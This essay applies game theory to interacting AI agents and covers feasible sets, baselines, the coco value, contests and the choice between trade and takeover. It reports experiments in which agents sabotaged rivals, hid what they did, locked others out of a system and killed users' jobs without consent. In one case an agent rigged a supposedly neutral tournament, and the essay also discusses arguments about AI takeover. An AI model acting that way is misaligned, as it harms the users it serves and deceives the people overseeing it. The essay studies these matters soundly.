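# Whether cooperation enlarges the joint feasible set of interacting AI agents

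## What agents can achieve jointly, and how it is measured

People increasingly delegate tasks to AI agents, programs that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision, and these agents increasingly interact with agents that work for somebody else. Two agents may try to book the same appointment, draw on the same computing budget, or negotiate a price with each other. What each obtains then depends on what the other does. Game theory, the mathematical study of such interdependent choices, provides terms for asking whether both can gain, one gains only if the other loses, or both lose.

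*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) proposed a research field around the joint gains. It defines cooperative AI as AI research that tries to help individuals, human or machine, find ways to improve their joint welfare. The field takes the agents' preferences as given and mainly studies what happens when there are several users, all of whose preferences count. Making an agent want what its user wants is a separate problem, which alignment research addresses. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that agents that serve their own users faithfully can still end up in conflict if the users' interests diverge.

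Whether cooperation enlarges what agents can achieve depends on what "can achieve" means. A game with two agents and four outcomes is enough to show why.

### One game, four outcomes

A game in its simplest form consists of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff function for each player, which assigns a number to every combination of actions. The players choose once and at the same time. The number stands for everything the player cares about, so an agent that cared about the other's fate would have different numbers. In the Prisoner's Dilemma each of two agents either cooperates or defects. With the payoffs that Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, used to test language models, and with agent 1's payoff written first, the game looks like this:

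| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 cooperates | (2, 2) | (0, 3) |
| Agent 1 defects | (3, 0) | (1, 1) |

In this prisoner's dilemma, an agent that switches from defecting to cooperating gives up 1 unit and hands the other agent 2. If agent 2 cooperates, agent 1 gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating; if agent 2 defects, agent 1 gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better either way, so it strictly dominates cooperating. Agent 2 faces the same choice, so both defect and get 1 each, although both would have preferred the outcome with 2 each. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium, meaning the only set of strategies from which no agent gains by deviating alone.

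Each pair of numbers in the table is a payoff vector, which can be plotted as a point with agent 1's payoff on the horizontal axis and agent 2's on the vertical. The agents can also agree on a joint lottery, such as a coin toss between two cells of the table, whose expected payoffs lie on the line segment between those two points. The feasible set is all the points that joint actions or joint lotteries can produce. In this game it is a rhombus with corners at (1, 1), (0, 3), (2, 2) and (3, 0). If x and y are the two agents' payoffs, a point is in the set exactly when 2x + y and x + 2y are both between 3 and 6.

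The equilibrium is at the lower left corner. The two sides that meet at (2, 2) form the Pareto frontier, the points where neither agent can gain unless the other loses. Not every point on the frontier improves on the equilibrium, since at (0, 3) and (3, 0) one agent does worse than under mutual defection. The Pareto improvements on (1, 1) are the points where both payoffs are at least 1 and at least one is higher. They fill a four-sided region with corners at (1, 1), (1, 2.5), (2, 2) and (2.5, 1), which has half the area of the rhombus. The most an agent could get by bargaining is therefore 2.5, through a fair lottery between (2, 2) and the outcome in which it alone defects.

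Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" for any outcome off the frontier when agents' interests partly overlap. By this definition, the two defectors are in conflict, although neither has attacked the other.

Joint lotteries add nothing in this game, because the agents can reach every point of the rhombus by randomising separately. They do matter in some other games. Suppose two agents must pick the same meeting time or get nothing, and the early slot is worth (2, 1) and the late one (1, 2). If they choose by a shared coin toss, each gets 1.5 on average. If each tosses its own coin, their choices match only half the time and each gets 0.75 on average. No other way of randomising separately reaches (1.5, 1.5) either.

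### Moving within the set and changing the set

If the two agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma can talk, toss a shared coin and sign a binding agreement, they can get from (1, 1) to (2, 2). This does not change the rhombus of feasible payoffs, which already contained (2, 2). The agreement only puts that point within the agents' reach. Playing the game many times does not enlarge the rhombus either, provided both agents weigh the rounds alike, because an average of points inside it is also inside it. In the literal sense, then, agents who choose jointly among fixed options do not enlarge their feasible set.

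Transfers, by contrast, make new payoff pairs feasible. If the agents can pay each other in units of payoff, they can divide the 4 units from mutual cooperation in any way, for instance (3.5, 0.5), which lies well outside the rhombus. The frontier becomes the straight line on which the payoffs add up to 4. The point (0, 3) is no longer on the frontier, because (0.5, 3.5) is better for both agents. In a starker example from Tewolde and colleagues, agent 1 chooses between an action that pays it 0 and one that pays it 1, while agent 2 can earn 10 only if agent 1 takes the action that pays 0. Without transfers, agent 1 can get at most 1. If agent 2 commits to paying 5 for the action that pays 0, both can get 5. The payment makes this payoff possible for agent 1 without increasing the total, which is 10 either way.

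New actions also change the feasible set. If the two agents in the dilemma could combine their data in a project worth 4 to each, the point (4, 4) would join the set, and every point on the old frontier would be inferior to it. Dafoe and colleagues observe that even in a game of pure conflict, adding an action that benefits the other player at a loss to the one taking it can create some common interest, as long as the players' underlying utilities are not perfectly negatively correlated.

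### Four things the claim can mean

The claim that cooperation enlarges the feasible set can mean any of four things. Literally, it means that more outcomes become possible, which is true only where the agents gain a transfer, a tool or a joint action that they lacked.

People who say that cooperation enlarges the feasible set often mean that more outcomes become sustainable among self-interested agents. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, only one point in the rhombus of feasible payoffs is an equilibrium, and an unenforceable promise to cooperate doesn't change that. Tewolde and colleagues prove that if every player strictly prefers some combination of actions to an equilibrium of a finite single-round game, then repetition, a sufficiently detailed record of reputations, a mediator or a contract can each support the preferred payoffs in equilibrium. Repetition and reputation also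 require a high enough chance of further rounds. Universal defection remains an equilibrium in the social dilemmas they study, so the agents may still settle on it.

Private information is a separate difficulty, because a joint plan can respond only to what the agents report. Suppose two users want one free slot, which is worth 4 to an urgent user and 1 to a user who can wait. Each user is urgent with probability one half, independently of the other, and only the user's own agent knows which. Giving the slot to the needier user would yield 3.25 on average. But since both kinds of user want the slot, an agent will make whichever report gives it the better chance. Without payments, no rule can let an agent's chance depend on its report and still get honest answers. The best achievable average is therefore 2.5, the same as a coin toss. Game theorists call the outcomes that meet this honesty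 requirement incentive-feasible, and to claim that cooperation enlarges that set is to claim that it brings better rules for eliciting or verifying information.

Finally, agents may fail to reach outcomes that are possible, stable and compatible with honest reporting, so a proof that an outcome is sustainable is weak evidence that agents will reach it. The best evidence of this is experimental. Tewolde and colleagues tested six language models, most of them from 2025, in four dilemma games. Without any supporting mechanism, the recent models almost always defected, as the theory predicts. GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, cooperated about half the time in most of the games, which the theory does not predict, so observed play can also fall outside the set of equilibria. Full cooperation was an equilibrium under both contracts and the more detailed reputation system. Yet on a scale from 0 for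 universal defection to 100 for full cooperation, the models averaged 80 with contracts and 23 with that reputation system.

The gap can be wide even when the agents' users share an interest in sensible compromise. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) gave each of 4 to 16 simulated researchers their own agent. The agents could message one another and shared one overnight budget of computing tokens, which was too small for all the jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved on average 30% of the value of the best possible use of the budget, which the paper calculated exactly. A coordinator, a single agent acting for all the users, achieved 64%. Both had the same jobs and budget, so a difference in what was possible cannot explain the coordinator's higher score.

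### Better off than what?

Researchers measure improvement against several benchmarks that are easy to confuse. The solo baseline is the payoff an agent gets without interacting. The guaranteed payoff is the most an agent can secure through its own choices, whatever the others do. The disagreement point gives the payoffs the agents get if they interact but fail to agree.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that defects is guaranteed at least 1, and agents without an agreement both defect and get 1, so the guaranteed payoff equals the disagreement point. The payoff table doesn't show the solo baseline, which depends on what the agents would have done if they had never met.

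A slightly larger example distinguishes the three. Two agents use one computing cluster, and each agent's payoff is the number of jobs it completes. Each would complete 5 if it had the cluster to itself. When both use it, each can share the capacity, take as much of it as possible, or sabotage the other by cancelling the other's jobs. An agent that sabotages also loses some of its own jobs.

| | Agent 2 shares | Agent 2 grabs | Agent 2 sabotages |
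|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 shares | (3, 3) | (1, 4) | (0, 2) |
| Agent 1 grabs | (4, 1) | (2, 2) | (1, 1) |
| Agent 1 sabotages | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |

Grabbing is the best choice whatever the other agent does, so without an agreement both grab and complete 2 jobs each, which is the disagreement point. Against a saboteur, an agent can guarantee itself only 1 job, by grabbing. If the agents agree to share, each completes 3 jobs. That is 2 more than it could guarantee against a saboteur, 1 more than at the disagreement point, and 2 fewer than in the solo baseline. All three comparisons are correct, so whether the agreement counts as a success depends on the baseline used.

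The three baselines have different uses. An operator deciding whether to put the two agents on one cluster should use the solo baseline. Agents that already share the cluster and cannot leave should compare a proposed deal with the disagreement point. No equilibrium gives an agent less than its guaranteed payoff, because an agent receiving less could do better by switching to its safe strategy.

The agents can also manipulate the disagreement point, which makes it a weaker yardstick. If agent 1 commits to sabotage whenever talks fail, agent 2's best reply is still to grab, and the payoffs from failure drop from 2 jobs each to 1. The gain from sharing then rises from 1 job each to 2, even though sharing itself yields no more than before.

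Experimenters also use baselines of their own, sometimes giving different ones the same name. In some of their environments, Paliskara and colleagues ran a "solo" condition in which one agent serves one user and nobody competes for the resource. This is a solo baseline in the sense used here. In *CooperBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, "solo" refers to one agent that implements two software features, compared with two agents that implement one each. This single agent is much closer to a coordinator. Pairs did worse than the single agent with every model tested, which is good evidence of poor coordination but doesn't show that either agent would have been better off if the other agent and its feature had never existed.

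The result also depends on whether an experiment scores individuals or the group. A move from (0, 3) to (2, 2) in the Prisoner's Dilemma raises the total from 3 to 4, but agent 2 loses by it, so it is no Pareto improvement. The same tension arose in the computing-budget experiment, where the GPT and Qwen agents often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent. Paliskara and colleagues found that episodes with such interference usually scored higher than episodes of the same scenario without it. The score measured the total value of completed work, so it could rise even when a user was worse off because another agent had killed their job.

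### Signs and sums

Ecologists classify the relation between two species by the effect each has on the other: positive, negative or none. *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests* (Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo, 2018) applies this scheme to artificial agents, with rewards in place of biological success. It merges the six relations into three groups to describe environments with more than two agents.

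| Effect on one agent | Effect on the other | Ecological name | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | Mutualism | Cooperation |
| + | 0 | Commensalism | Cooperation |
| 0 | 0 | Neutralism | Neutralism |
| 0 | − | Amensalism | Competition |
| + | − | Predation or parasitism | Competition |
| − | − | Competition | Competition |

Each sign in the table compares one agent's payoff in one outcome with a baseline, most naturally the solo baseline. The table is therefore not a finer version of the distinction between zero-sum games, in which the payoffs add up to the same constant in every outcome, and positive-sum games, in which agents can raise the total. That distinction depends on how the total varies across all of a game's outcomes, without reference to a baseline.

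A single game can therefore show several signs. Suppose each agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma would get 1.5 by staying away. Mutual cooperation is then mutualism, mutual defection is competition, and the outcome (3, 0) is parasitism. The sign of a single outcome also depends on what the agents could get alone. Suppose two agents evenly split a fixed prize of 4, which makes the game zero-sum in the sense above. The interaction is mutualism if neither could have had any of the prize alone, since each gets 2 instead of 0, but it is competition if each could have earned 3 elsewhere. Parasitism can also raise the total. If each agent would get 1 alone, the outcome (3, 0) harms one of them but raises the sum from 2 to 3.

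Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo measure whether an environment is cooperative or competitive by the correlation between two agents' rewards as the population of agents varies. Teammates who receive the same reward score 1, and opponents in a zero-sum contest between two teams score −1. This is a sensible way to detect rivalry, but it cannot recover the signs in the table, because adding a constant to every reward can turn a loss against the baseline into a gain without changing the correlation. It can also hide joint gains. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the correlation between the payoffs across the four outcomes, equally weighted, is −0.8, which is close to the value for pure opposition, even though mutual cooperation gives both agents twice their equilibrium payoff.

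The merger into three groups also obscures a large difference in incentives, because it counts both parasitism and mutual harm as competition. Under mutual harm, both agents fall below their solo baselines, so both have a reason to leave or renegotiate. A parasite has every reason to continue, so whether the interaction ends depends on whether its victim can leave.

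## Shared and opposed interests

### Zero-sum games with two and three agents

In a two-player zero-sum game, no agreement can make both agents better off. Suppose the two payoffs always add to c. An outcome that gives agent 1 a payoff of x then gives agent 2 c − x, so all outcomes lie on one downward-sloping line. A lottery between two points on a line is also on the line, so the feasible set is a line segment that runs from agent 1's worst outcome to its best. Any move along the segment helps one agent and hurts the other by the same amount. Every point, including those reached through poor play, is therefore on the Pareto frontier.

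A game can be zero-sum in money without being zero-sum in payoffs. If two agents have bet their budgets on a coin toss and both dislike risk, both would rather cancel the bet, even though their total money is the same either way.

Payments between the agents don't help in a zero-sum game either. Kalai and Kalai (2011) point out in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* that when two agents can pay each other freely, the feasible payoffs of any game fill a band between two parallel lines. One line marks the smallest total the agents can produce and the other marks the largest. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the totals run from 2 to 4. In a zero-sum game, the two lines coincide, and a payment only moves the agents along the line.

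With three agents, a constant total still makes every outcome Pareto efficient for the three together, but two of them can now gain at the expense of the third. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, analyse a game called Matching, in which three players each pick one of two actions and divide a prize of 1. If all pick the same action, each gets 1/3. Otherwise the odd one out gets nothing and the other two get 1/2 each. Suppose agent 3 always picks the same action. Agents 1 and 2 then face this game:

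| | Agent 2 picks the opposite action | Agent 2 copies agent 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 picks the opposite action | (1/2, 1/2) | (0, 1/2) |
| Agent 1 copies agent 3 | (1/2, 0) | (1/3, 1/3) |

If agents 1 and 2 both pick the opposite action, each gains 1/6 and agent 3 loses its 1/3. But if only one of them does so, it gets nothing. Hughes and colleagues simulated agents that learn by gradually adjusting their strategies towards higher reward. From almost any starting point, agents 1 and 2 both ended up copying agent 3.

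The learners did even worse in a companion game, Odd One Out, where a player wins the whole prize if its action differs from the other two and all three get 1/3 if they match. Against a fixed agent 3, the other two could toss a coin to decide which of them differs, and average 1/2 each. Instead, both learned to differ from agent 3, so agent 3 was the odd one out and won the whole prize. Hughes and colleagues also randomly generated 1,000 symmetric three-player games of this kind. In 54% of them, the third player could fix its strategy so that the other two faced a social dilemma. So agents can need trust to cooperate even when the game as a whole is zero-sum.

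An ally may even gain by giving resources away. *Forming Alliances in the Fog of War* (2026) studies two players who fight a common adversary in separate contests. Each side spreads a limited budget over the prizes. One player can give part of its budget to the other before the adversary divides its own budget between the two contests. In some of these games, the transfer benefits both players. The giver has less to spend, so it gains only because the adversary moves some of its budget to the other contest.

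### A shared part and an opposed part

Most interactions between two agents involve both shared and opposed interests. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, separate the two with a formula. Let A be the table of agent 1's payoffs and B the table of agent 2's. The shared part of the game gives both agents the average, (A + B)/2, in every cell. The opposed part gives agent 1 half the difference, (A − B)/2, and agent 2 the negative of that amount. The two parts sum to the original game.

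In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that switches from cooperating to defecting lowers the shared part of both agents' payoffs by 0.5. It also raises the opposed part of its own payoff by 1.5 and lowers the other agent's by the same amount. In total, the defecting agent gains 1 and the other loses 2.

Kalai and Kalai use the split to define the cooperative-competitive value, or coco value, a fair and efficient result for two agents that can sign binding agreements and pay each other. It gives each agent the highest payoff in the shared part, plus what that agent can guarantee itself in the opposed part. The opposed part is zero-sum, so one agent's guarantee is the other's with the sign reversed.

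Suppose agent 1 can run either a large job or a small one. The large job works only if agent 2 grants access to its data. The small job needs no access and is also of some use to agent 2.

| | Agent 2 grants access | Agent 2 refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 runs the large job | (8, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Agent 1 runs the small job | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |

The shared part is 4 and 0 in the top row, and 2 and 2 in the bottom row. Its maximum is 4, from the large job with access. The opposed part, from agent 1's side, is 4 and 0 in the top row, and 1 and 1 in the bottom row. Agent 1 can guarantee itself 1 there by running the small job, and agent 2 can limit it to 1 by refusing access. The coco value is therefore (4 + 1, 4 − 1), or (5, 3). The agents reach it by running the large job with access, which yields (8, 0), after which agent 1 transfers 3 units to agent 2.

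The same result follows from what happens if talks fail. Agent 2 refuses, agent 1 runs the small job, and they get (3, 1). A deal raises the total from 4 to 8, and each agent receives half of the extra 4, so they get (5, 3). Agent 2 contributes only permission, which takes no effort to give. If it gave permission unconditionally, it would get 0, so its 3 units come entirely from being able to refuse.

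Rong and Halpern (2018), in *Cooperative Equilibrium*, note that agents cannot always achieve the coco value without side payments. They cannot achieve it here because it gives agent 2 more than 1. No cell of the table does, so no lottery over the cells does either.

Kalai and Kalai illustrate the coco value with two hot-dog sellers who each choose between an airport with demand for 40 hot dogs and a beach with demand for 100. The first seller earns $1 per hot dog and the second $2, and they split the demand if they choose the same place. Each does better at the beach whatever the other does, so without an agreement both go there and earn $50 and $100. Under the coco value, the first seller takes the airport, and the second takes the beach and pays the first seller $55. They end up with $95 and $145, each $45 more than without an agreement.

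Kalai and Kalai prove that the coco value is the only rule that meets a short list of conditions. Two of the conditions are that the total must be as large as possible and that giving an agent an additional action must never lower its value. Equilibrium payoffs can violate both. The definition covers only two agents, because a zero-sum game with more than two doesn't have a single value that each side can guarantee. *Cooperative strategic games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2021) gives a formula for any number of agents that agrees with the coco value when there are two.

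Kalai and Kalai offer the coco value as a recommendation for an arbitrator, not as a prediction. It rewards the power to do harm. Suppose two agents each earn 5 without needing each other, but agent 1 can give up 1 unit to destroy 4 of agent 2's. The shared part is at most 5, and in the opposed part agent 1 can guarantee itself (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5 by attacking. The coco value is therefore (6.5, 3.5), so agent 2 transfers 1.5 to agent 1 to avoid the attack and ends below its solo baseline. Nobody attacks and the total is as high as possible, but the interaction is parasitic. If the attack reduced both agents' payoffs equally, the threat would not affect the value.

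### Splitting a game by its incentives

*Flows and Decompositions of Games* (Candogan, Menache and colleagues, 2010) divides games differently, by what an agent gains or loses when it alone changes its action. The nonstrategic part of an agent's payoff depends only on what the others do, so the agent cannot influence it. In the potential part, when one agent changes its action, a single function of everyone's actions, called the potential, changes by the same amount as that agent's payoff. The agents therefore behave as if they were all maximising the potential, and the outcome where it is highest is an equilibrium. The harmonic part contains incentives that form cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors, where after any pair of choices at least one player would like to have chosen differently. A game with no potential part almost never has an equilibrium in which the agents each choose a definite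 action, but it always has one in which every agent picks among its actions with equal probability.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma the harmonic part is zero. An agent gains 1 by defecting whatever the other does, so the potential can be the number of defectors. The potential part gives an agent 0.5 for defecting and −0.5 for cooperating. The nonstrategic part gives it 2.5 if the other agent cooperates and 0.5 if the other defects. The harm two defectors do to each other is therefore entirely in the nonstrategic part, which doesn't affect their choices. Without that part, mutual defection would be the best outcome for both.

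Candogan and colleagues prove that for any game with pure-strategy equilibria, there is another game with the same potential and harmonic parts, and so the same incentives to change action, in which those equilibria are the Pareto-optimal outcomes. Incentives alone therefore don't determine whether self-interested agents end up on the Pareto frontier.

One objection to the simpler split into shared and opposed parts is that it can change when the incentives do not. Suppose agent 1 receives a bonus of 2 whenever agent 2 cooperates. The bonus does not change agent 1's incentives, but its shared and opposed payoffs both rise by 1 when agent 2 cooperates. The opposed part can also contain very little strategic conflict. In the opposed part of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent does best by defecting whatever the other does, so the incentives do not form a cycle and the opposed part is itself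 a potential game.

This is a good objection if the aim is to predict what agents will do without an agreement. It is weaker if the aim is to find what an agreement could add, because an agent can often offer the other payoffs that the other cannot influence itself. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agent 2's cooperation is worth 2 units to agent 1. This gain is entirely nonstrategic, and it is agent 1's reason to sign a contract. The shared part reflects such gains.

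### Whether fixed resources make an interaction zero-sum

People sometimes argue that agents competing for a fixed stock of resources, such as land or computing power, must be in a zero-sum game if each values an additional unit as much as the last. The argument has come up in discussions of whether humans could bargain with AI systems that have different goals. It is valid under strict conditions. There must be only one kind of resource, and the agents must be unable to change its total or use any of it up. Each agent must also care only about its own share, with a payoff proportional to that share. Measured in units of the resource, the payoffs then add up to the stock.

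In practice, agents usually have more than one kind of resource to divide. *"Zero Sum," Framing Games, and Pareto* gives the example of a family dividing a cake in which the children want more icing and the parent wants more chocolate cake, so everyone can get more of what they like. The gain does not depend on diminishing returns. Suppose two agents divide 10 daytime and 10 night-time hours on a computer. Agent 1 values a daytime hour at 2 and a night-time hour at 1, and agent 2 does the reverse. If they split both kinds equally, each gets a value of 15. If each takes all the hours it prefers, each gets 20. This gain disappears if both value the two kinds of hour in the same ratio, for instance because they are running the same sort of job. Two agents who disagree about the odds of an event can also make a bet from which both expect to profit, although only one of them will actually profit.

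Fighting usually uses up resources, which gives even agents with identical tastes a reason to settle. Suppose two agents want a stock of 100, agent 1 would win a fight for all of it with probability 0.7, and each would use up resources worth 10 in the fight. Agent 1 expects a net 60 from fighting and agent 2 expects 20. Any peaceful division that gives agent 1 between 60 and 80 is at least as good for both. The width of this range equals the total resources the fight would use up, so if fighting used up nothing, the agents would gain nothing by avoiding it.

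The agents may fail to settle even when fighting is costly. If agent 2 thinks its chance of winning is 0.6 rather than 0.3, it will demand at least 50, and no division satisfies both. A settlement can also fail if one agent could use its share to prepare a later attack and cannot credibly promise not to.

Shared knowledge is another source of joint gains, because one agent can use a fact without leaving less of it for the other. If two agents each hold 50 units and each must spend 10 to learn the same thing, they keep 40 each. If each spends 5 and they share the result, they keep 45 each. The same applies to protection against a danger that threatens both. The agents may miss either gain because each would rather wait for the other to spend the units. If the knowledge is mainly useful for beating the other agent, sharing it may also lose an agent more than it saves. Once both have learned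 what they need, sharing brings no further joint gain.

The agents may also care about some of the same things. If agent 2 values part of what agent 1 produces with its share, the total depends on how the agents use the resources as well as on who holds them. This does not hold if neither agent values what the other makes.

A fixed stock therefore does not by itself make an interaction zero-sum. But if the joint gains are small relative to the stock, the agents' interests are nearly opposed. If the research in the example used 1 unit instead of 10, sharing it would add half a unit to holdings of 49. Once two agents who can pay each other have found the plan with the largest total, dividing that total is zero-sum. *"Zero Sum," Framing Games, and Pareto* describes a salary negotiation this way. The employee gains every dollar of salary that the employer loses, although both would rather agree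 than walk away.

### Contests over a fixed prize

When agents spend resources to win a prize of fixed size, their spending makes the interaction negative-sum. The standard model is the Tullock contest, named after the economist Gordon Tullock. Each agent chooses how much to spend, and its share of the prize, or its chance of winning all of it, equals its share of the total spending. If the prize is V, an agent that spends x while the others together spend y gets

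V · x/(x + y) − x.

If an agent spends x and the others spend y in total, spending slightly more raises its share of a prize worth V at the rate y/(x + y)². The agent therefore gains by spending more until V · y/(x + y)² falls to 1. With n equal agents, y is (n − 1)x, so each spends V(n − 1)/n² and together they spend (n − 1)/n of the prize.

| Number of agents | Share of the prize spent | What each agent keeps | What each would get from an equal split without spending |
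|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | V/4 | V/2 |
| 3 | 67% | V/9 | V/3 |
| 10 | 90% | V/100 | V/10 |

Each agent still comes out slightly ahead if none of them owned any of the prize beforehand. If they owned equal shares, the contest leaves them all worse off. Yet no agent can gain by cutting its spending alone.

*Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games* (Hwang and Rey-Bellet, 2018) shows that contests of this type have the same incentives as a zero-sum game. If every agent received a payment equal to the average spending of its rivals, minus an equal share of the prize, the payoffs would always sum to zero. An agent cannot influence its own payment, so its best choice would stay the same. Contestants therefore respond to one another as players in a zero-sum game do, even though they could all gain by spending less.

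Whether the spending is wasted depends on where it goes. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026), language-model agents bid for shares of a network's capacity under the same payoff formula. Bidders in such a system pay their bids to the network's operator, so the operator gains what they lose. If the bidders agree to bid less, they move towards their own frontier at the operator's expense.

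The agents in this experiment were copies of Google's Gemini Pro. Told to maximise their immediate profit, they settled at the equilibrium. If two agents each value the whole capacity at 2, each bids 0.5 at the equilibrium and keeps a profit of 0.5. In another condition, the agents played ten rounds with a prompt explaining that if they all cut their bids by the same factor, they would pay less for the same allocation. The prompt also advised them to signal with a low bid, match low bids and punish high ones. With this prompt, pairs of agents cut their bids and approached the frontier. In one round, an agent reasoned that if both bid 0.1, each would keep 0.9.

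The prompt supplied both the insight and the strategy, so this is evidence that the agents could carry out a cooperative plan, but only weak evidence that they would think of one. Yao and colleagues found that groups of more than two agents approached the frontier only when the agents could see one another's individual bids, not just the total.

Agents without such advice can waste a great deal. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents managed job queues on a system with limited bandwidth and had no other means of coordinating. To get their own jobs through, they set up programs that sent requests up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117.

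### Three agents with incompatible instructions

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also tested what happens when agents' instructions cannot all be carried out. It gave three copies of the same model a machine each. A server program ran on a fourth machine, and Anthropic told each copy to rewrite it in a different programming language. At the start, none of the agents knew about the others. Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model and observed the agents for four hours in each episode.

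Agents of every model tested soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They began to sabotage the others' work while protecting their own, and some disguised what they were doing. Anthropic sorted the episodes by how the conflict ended. Some ended by force, when one agent shut the others out of the system, and some by passivity, when all but one gave up. Others ended in a truce, when all three agreed to stand down or to settle the matter in some other way. Some conflicts were still going on when the four hours ran out.

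Claude Mythos 5 ended 98% of its episodes in a truce. Two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended most of their episodes by force or left them unsettled. Anthropic cautions against concluding that more capable models are simply more cooperative, because the Mythos models often locked the other agents out first and made peace afterwards. Each episode used three copies of the same model, so the results may not apply to agents that reason differently from one another.

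The game resembles a contest for a single prize, since the program can end up in only one of the three languages. A truce ends the destruction, which helps anyone who needs the program to work, but it does not by itself complete anyone's task. In many of the successful truces, the agents cleaned up the damage, explained the conflict and asked for a human to step in.

In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents devised their own way to choose a winner, a tournament comparing how well the program performed in each language. Before the results are in, a tournament is much like a joint lottery because each agent has some chance of winning without the losses a fight would cause. The chances need not be equal. In one case, the agent assigned to Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral to the others but would probably favour Rust. Rust won, and the agents assigned to Go and TypeScript conceded,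 abandoning their own instructions. A user who mainly wanted a fast, working program would have gained from this, but one who needed it in Go would have got nothing.

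## Dependence, trade and rivalry over resources

### Comparative advantage

Two agents can gain from each other even when one of them is better at everything. Suppose agent A can make 4 proofs or 4 translations in an hour, agent B can make 1 proof or 2 translations, and each has 6 hours on its own machine. If each spends half its time on proofs and half on translations, A makes 12 of each and B makes 3 proofs and 6 translations, for a total of 15 proofs and 18 translations. If B only translates, it makes 12 translations. A can then make the other 6 in 1.5 hours and spend its remaining 4.5 hours making 18 proofs. The total rises to 18 proofs and 18 translations, although neither agent has worked longer or faster.

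The gain comes from a difference in opportunity cost, which is what an agent gives up to do something else. A gives up one proof for each translation, while B gives up only half a proof. B therefore has a comparative advantage in translating, even though A translates twice as fast. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* credits the economist David Ricardo with formalising the idea in 1817, and illustrates it with a master weaver who leaves the winding of bobbins to an apprentice. The master would wind them better, but an hour of the master's time is worth more at the loom. If B could make 1 proof or 1 translation an hour, both agents would give up one proof per translation, and specialising would add nothing, even though A would still be four times as fast.

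To share the gain, the agents have to exchange what they make. If A wants 12 translations, as before, it must get 6 from B. A gains if it gives less than one proof for each translation, and B gains if it receives more than half a proof. At a rate of three quarters of a proof per translation, A ends with 13.5 proofs and B with 4.5. Each then has 1.5 more proofs than it would have made alone and the same number of translations. The whole gain of 3 proofs would go to A at a rate of half a proof per translation, and to B at a rate of one proof.

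This kind of cooperation literally enlarges the feasible set, because an agent that cannot trade can use only what it makes itself. A can make at most 24 items in 6 hours, but it has 25.5 after the exchange. B would need 7.5 hours to make alone what it has after the exchange.

The gain is small, however, and the effort of arranging the trade can easily outweigh it. A can write three proofs in 45 minutes, so if A needs longer than that to explain the work to B and check the results, the agents produce more by working separately. A commenter on *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, an essay on the limits of Ricardo's model, lists monitoring, testing, lower quality and delay among the drawbacks of such trades. The commenter compares hiring a much less capable agent to letting a toddler cook dinner, where the help may have negative value.

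### Trade and takeover

So far, the alternative to trade has been for each agent to work alone. Suppose A could take over B's machine and run on both. It would then have 12 machine-hours, enough to make 24 proofs and 24 translations. In the exchange above, A would have only 15 proofs and 12 translations even if it kept the whole gain. A would therefore do better by taking over B's machine than by trading, although trading is still better for A than working alone.

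In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky (2024) raises this objection to the hope that humans could protect themselves by trading with far more capable AI systems. He accepts Ricardo's result but argues that it does not imply that buying another party's labour is more profitable than taking its land. In the example, B's whole day of translating is worth at most 12 proofs to A, because A could make the 12 translations itself by giving up 12 proofs. B's machine is worth 24 proofs to A. B's labour is therefore worth less to A than the machine B needs to work.

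*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that Ricardo compared trade with self-sufficiency, which assumes that each party can choose to be left alone. Horses never had that choice, so the theory did not apply to them even when their labour was in demand. A ruler who conquered a neighbouring country would still do best to assign each country the work in which it had a comparative advantage, but whether the conquered country benefited would depend on what the ruler wanted.

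A could also use B's machine with B's consent. With both machines, A makes 9 more proofs and 6 more translations than the two agents would make separately. Suppose A gives B 6 proofs and 8 translations as rent. B then has 3 more proofs and 2 more translations than it would have made alone, while A keeps 18 proofs and 16 translations. Both do better than they could by exchanging translations for proofs. An agreement can therefore produce as much as a takeover, and B's share depends on whether A needs its permission. But B no longer does any work, so if it loses control of the machine, it has nothing left to trade. The rent would also have to be higher if B, or the person it works for, wanted B itself to keep running.

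Efficiency alone gives B no protection. Piccione and Rubinstein (2007), in *Equilibrium in the Jungle*, model an economy in which stronger agents can take whatever weaker agents hold without using up any resources. Each agent can consume only a limited amount. The strongest takes the goods it likes best, the next strongest chooses from what remains, and so on down the ranking. Under standard assumptions about preferences, they prove that the result is on the Pareto frontier, so a weak agent could gain only if a stronger one gave up something it preferred to keep. Without the limits on consumption, the strongest agent would take everything and the others would get nothing.

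Yudkowsky doubts that highly capable AI systems would want only limited resources. An AI that captured all of the Sun's output would lose less than a billionth of it by leaving Earth its sunlight. Yudkowsky expects the AI to accept even that loss only if it cares about something on Earth.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) respond by proposing that AI systems have legal rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm done to them. Humans and AI systems could then make many small, mutually beneficial deals. Salib and Goldstein argue that this would make peace the better strategy for both sides, because trade creates value over time while violence destroys it. They do not expect these rights to prevent every catastrophic conflict.

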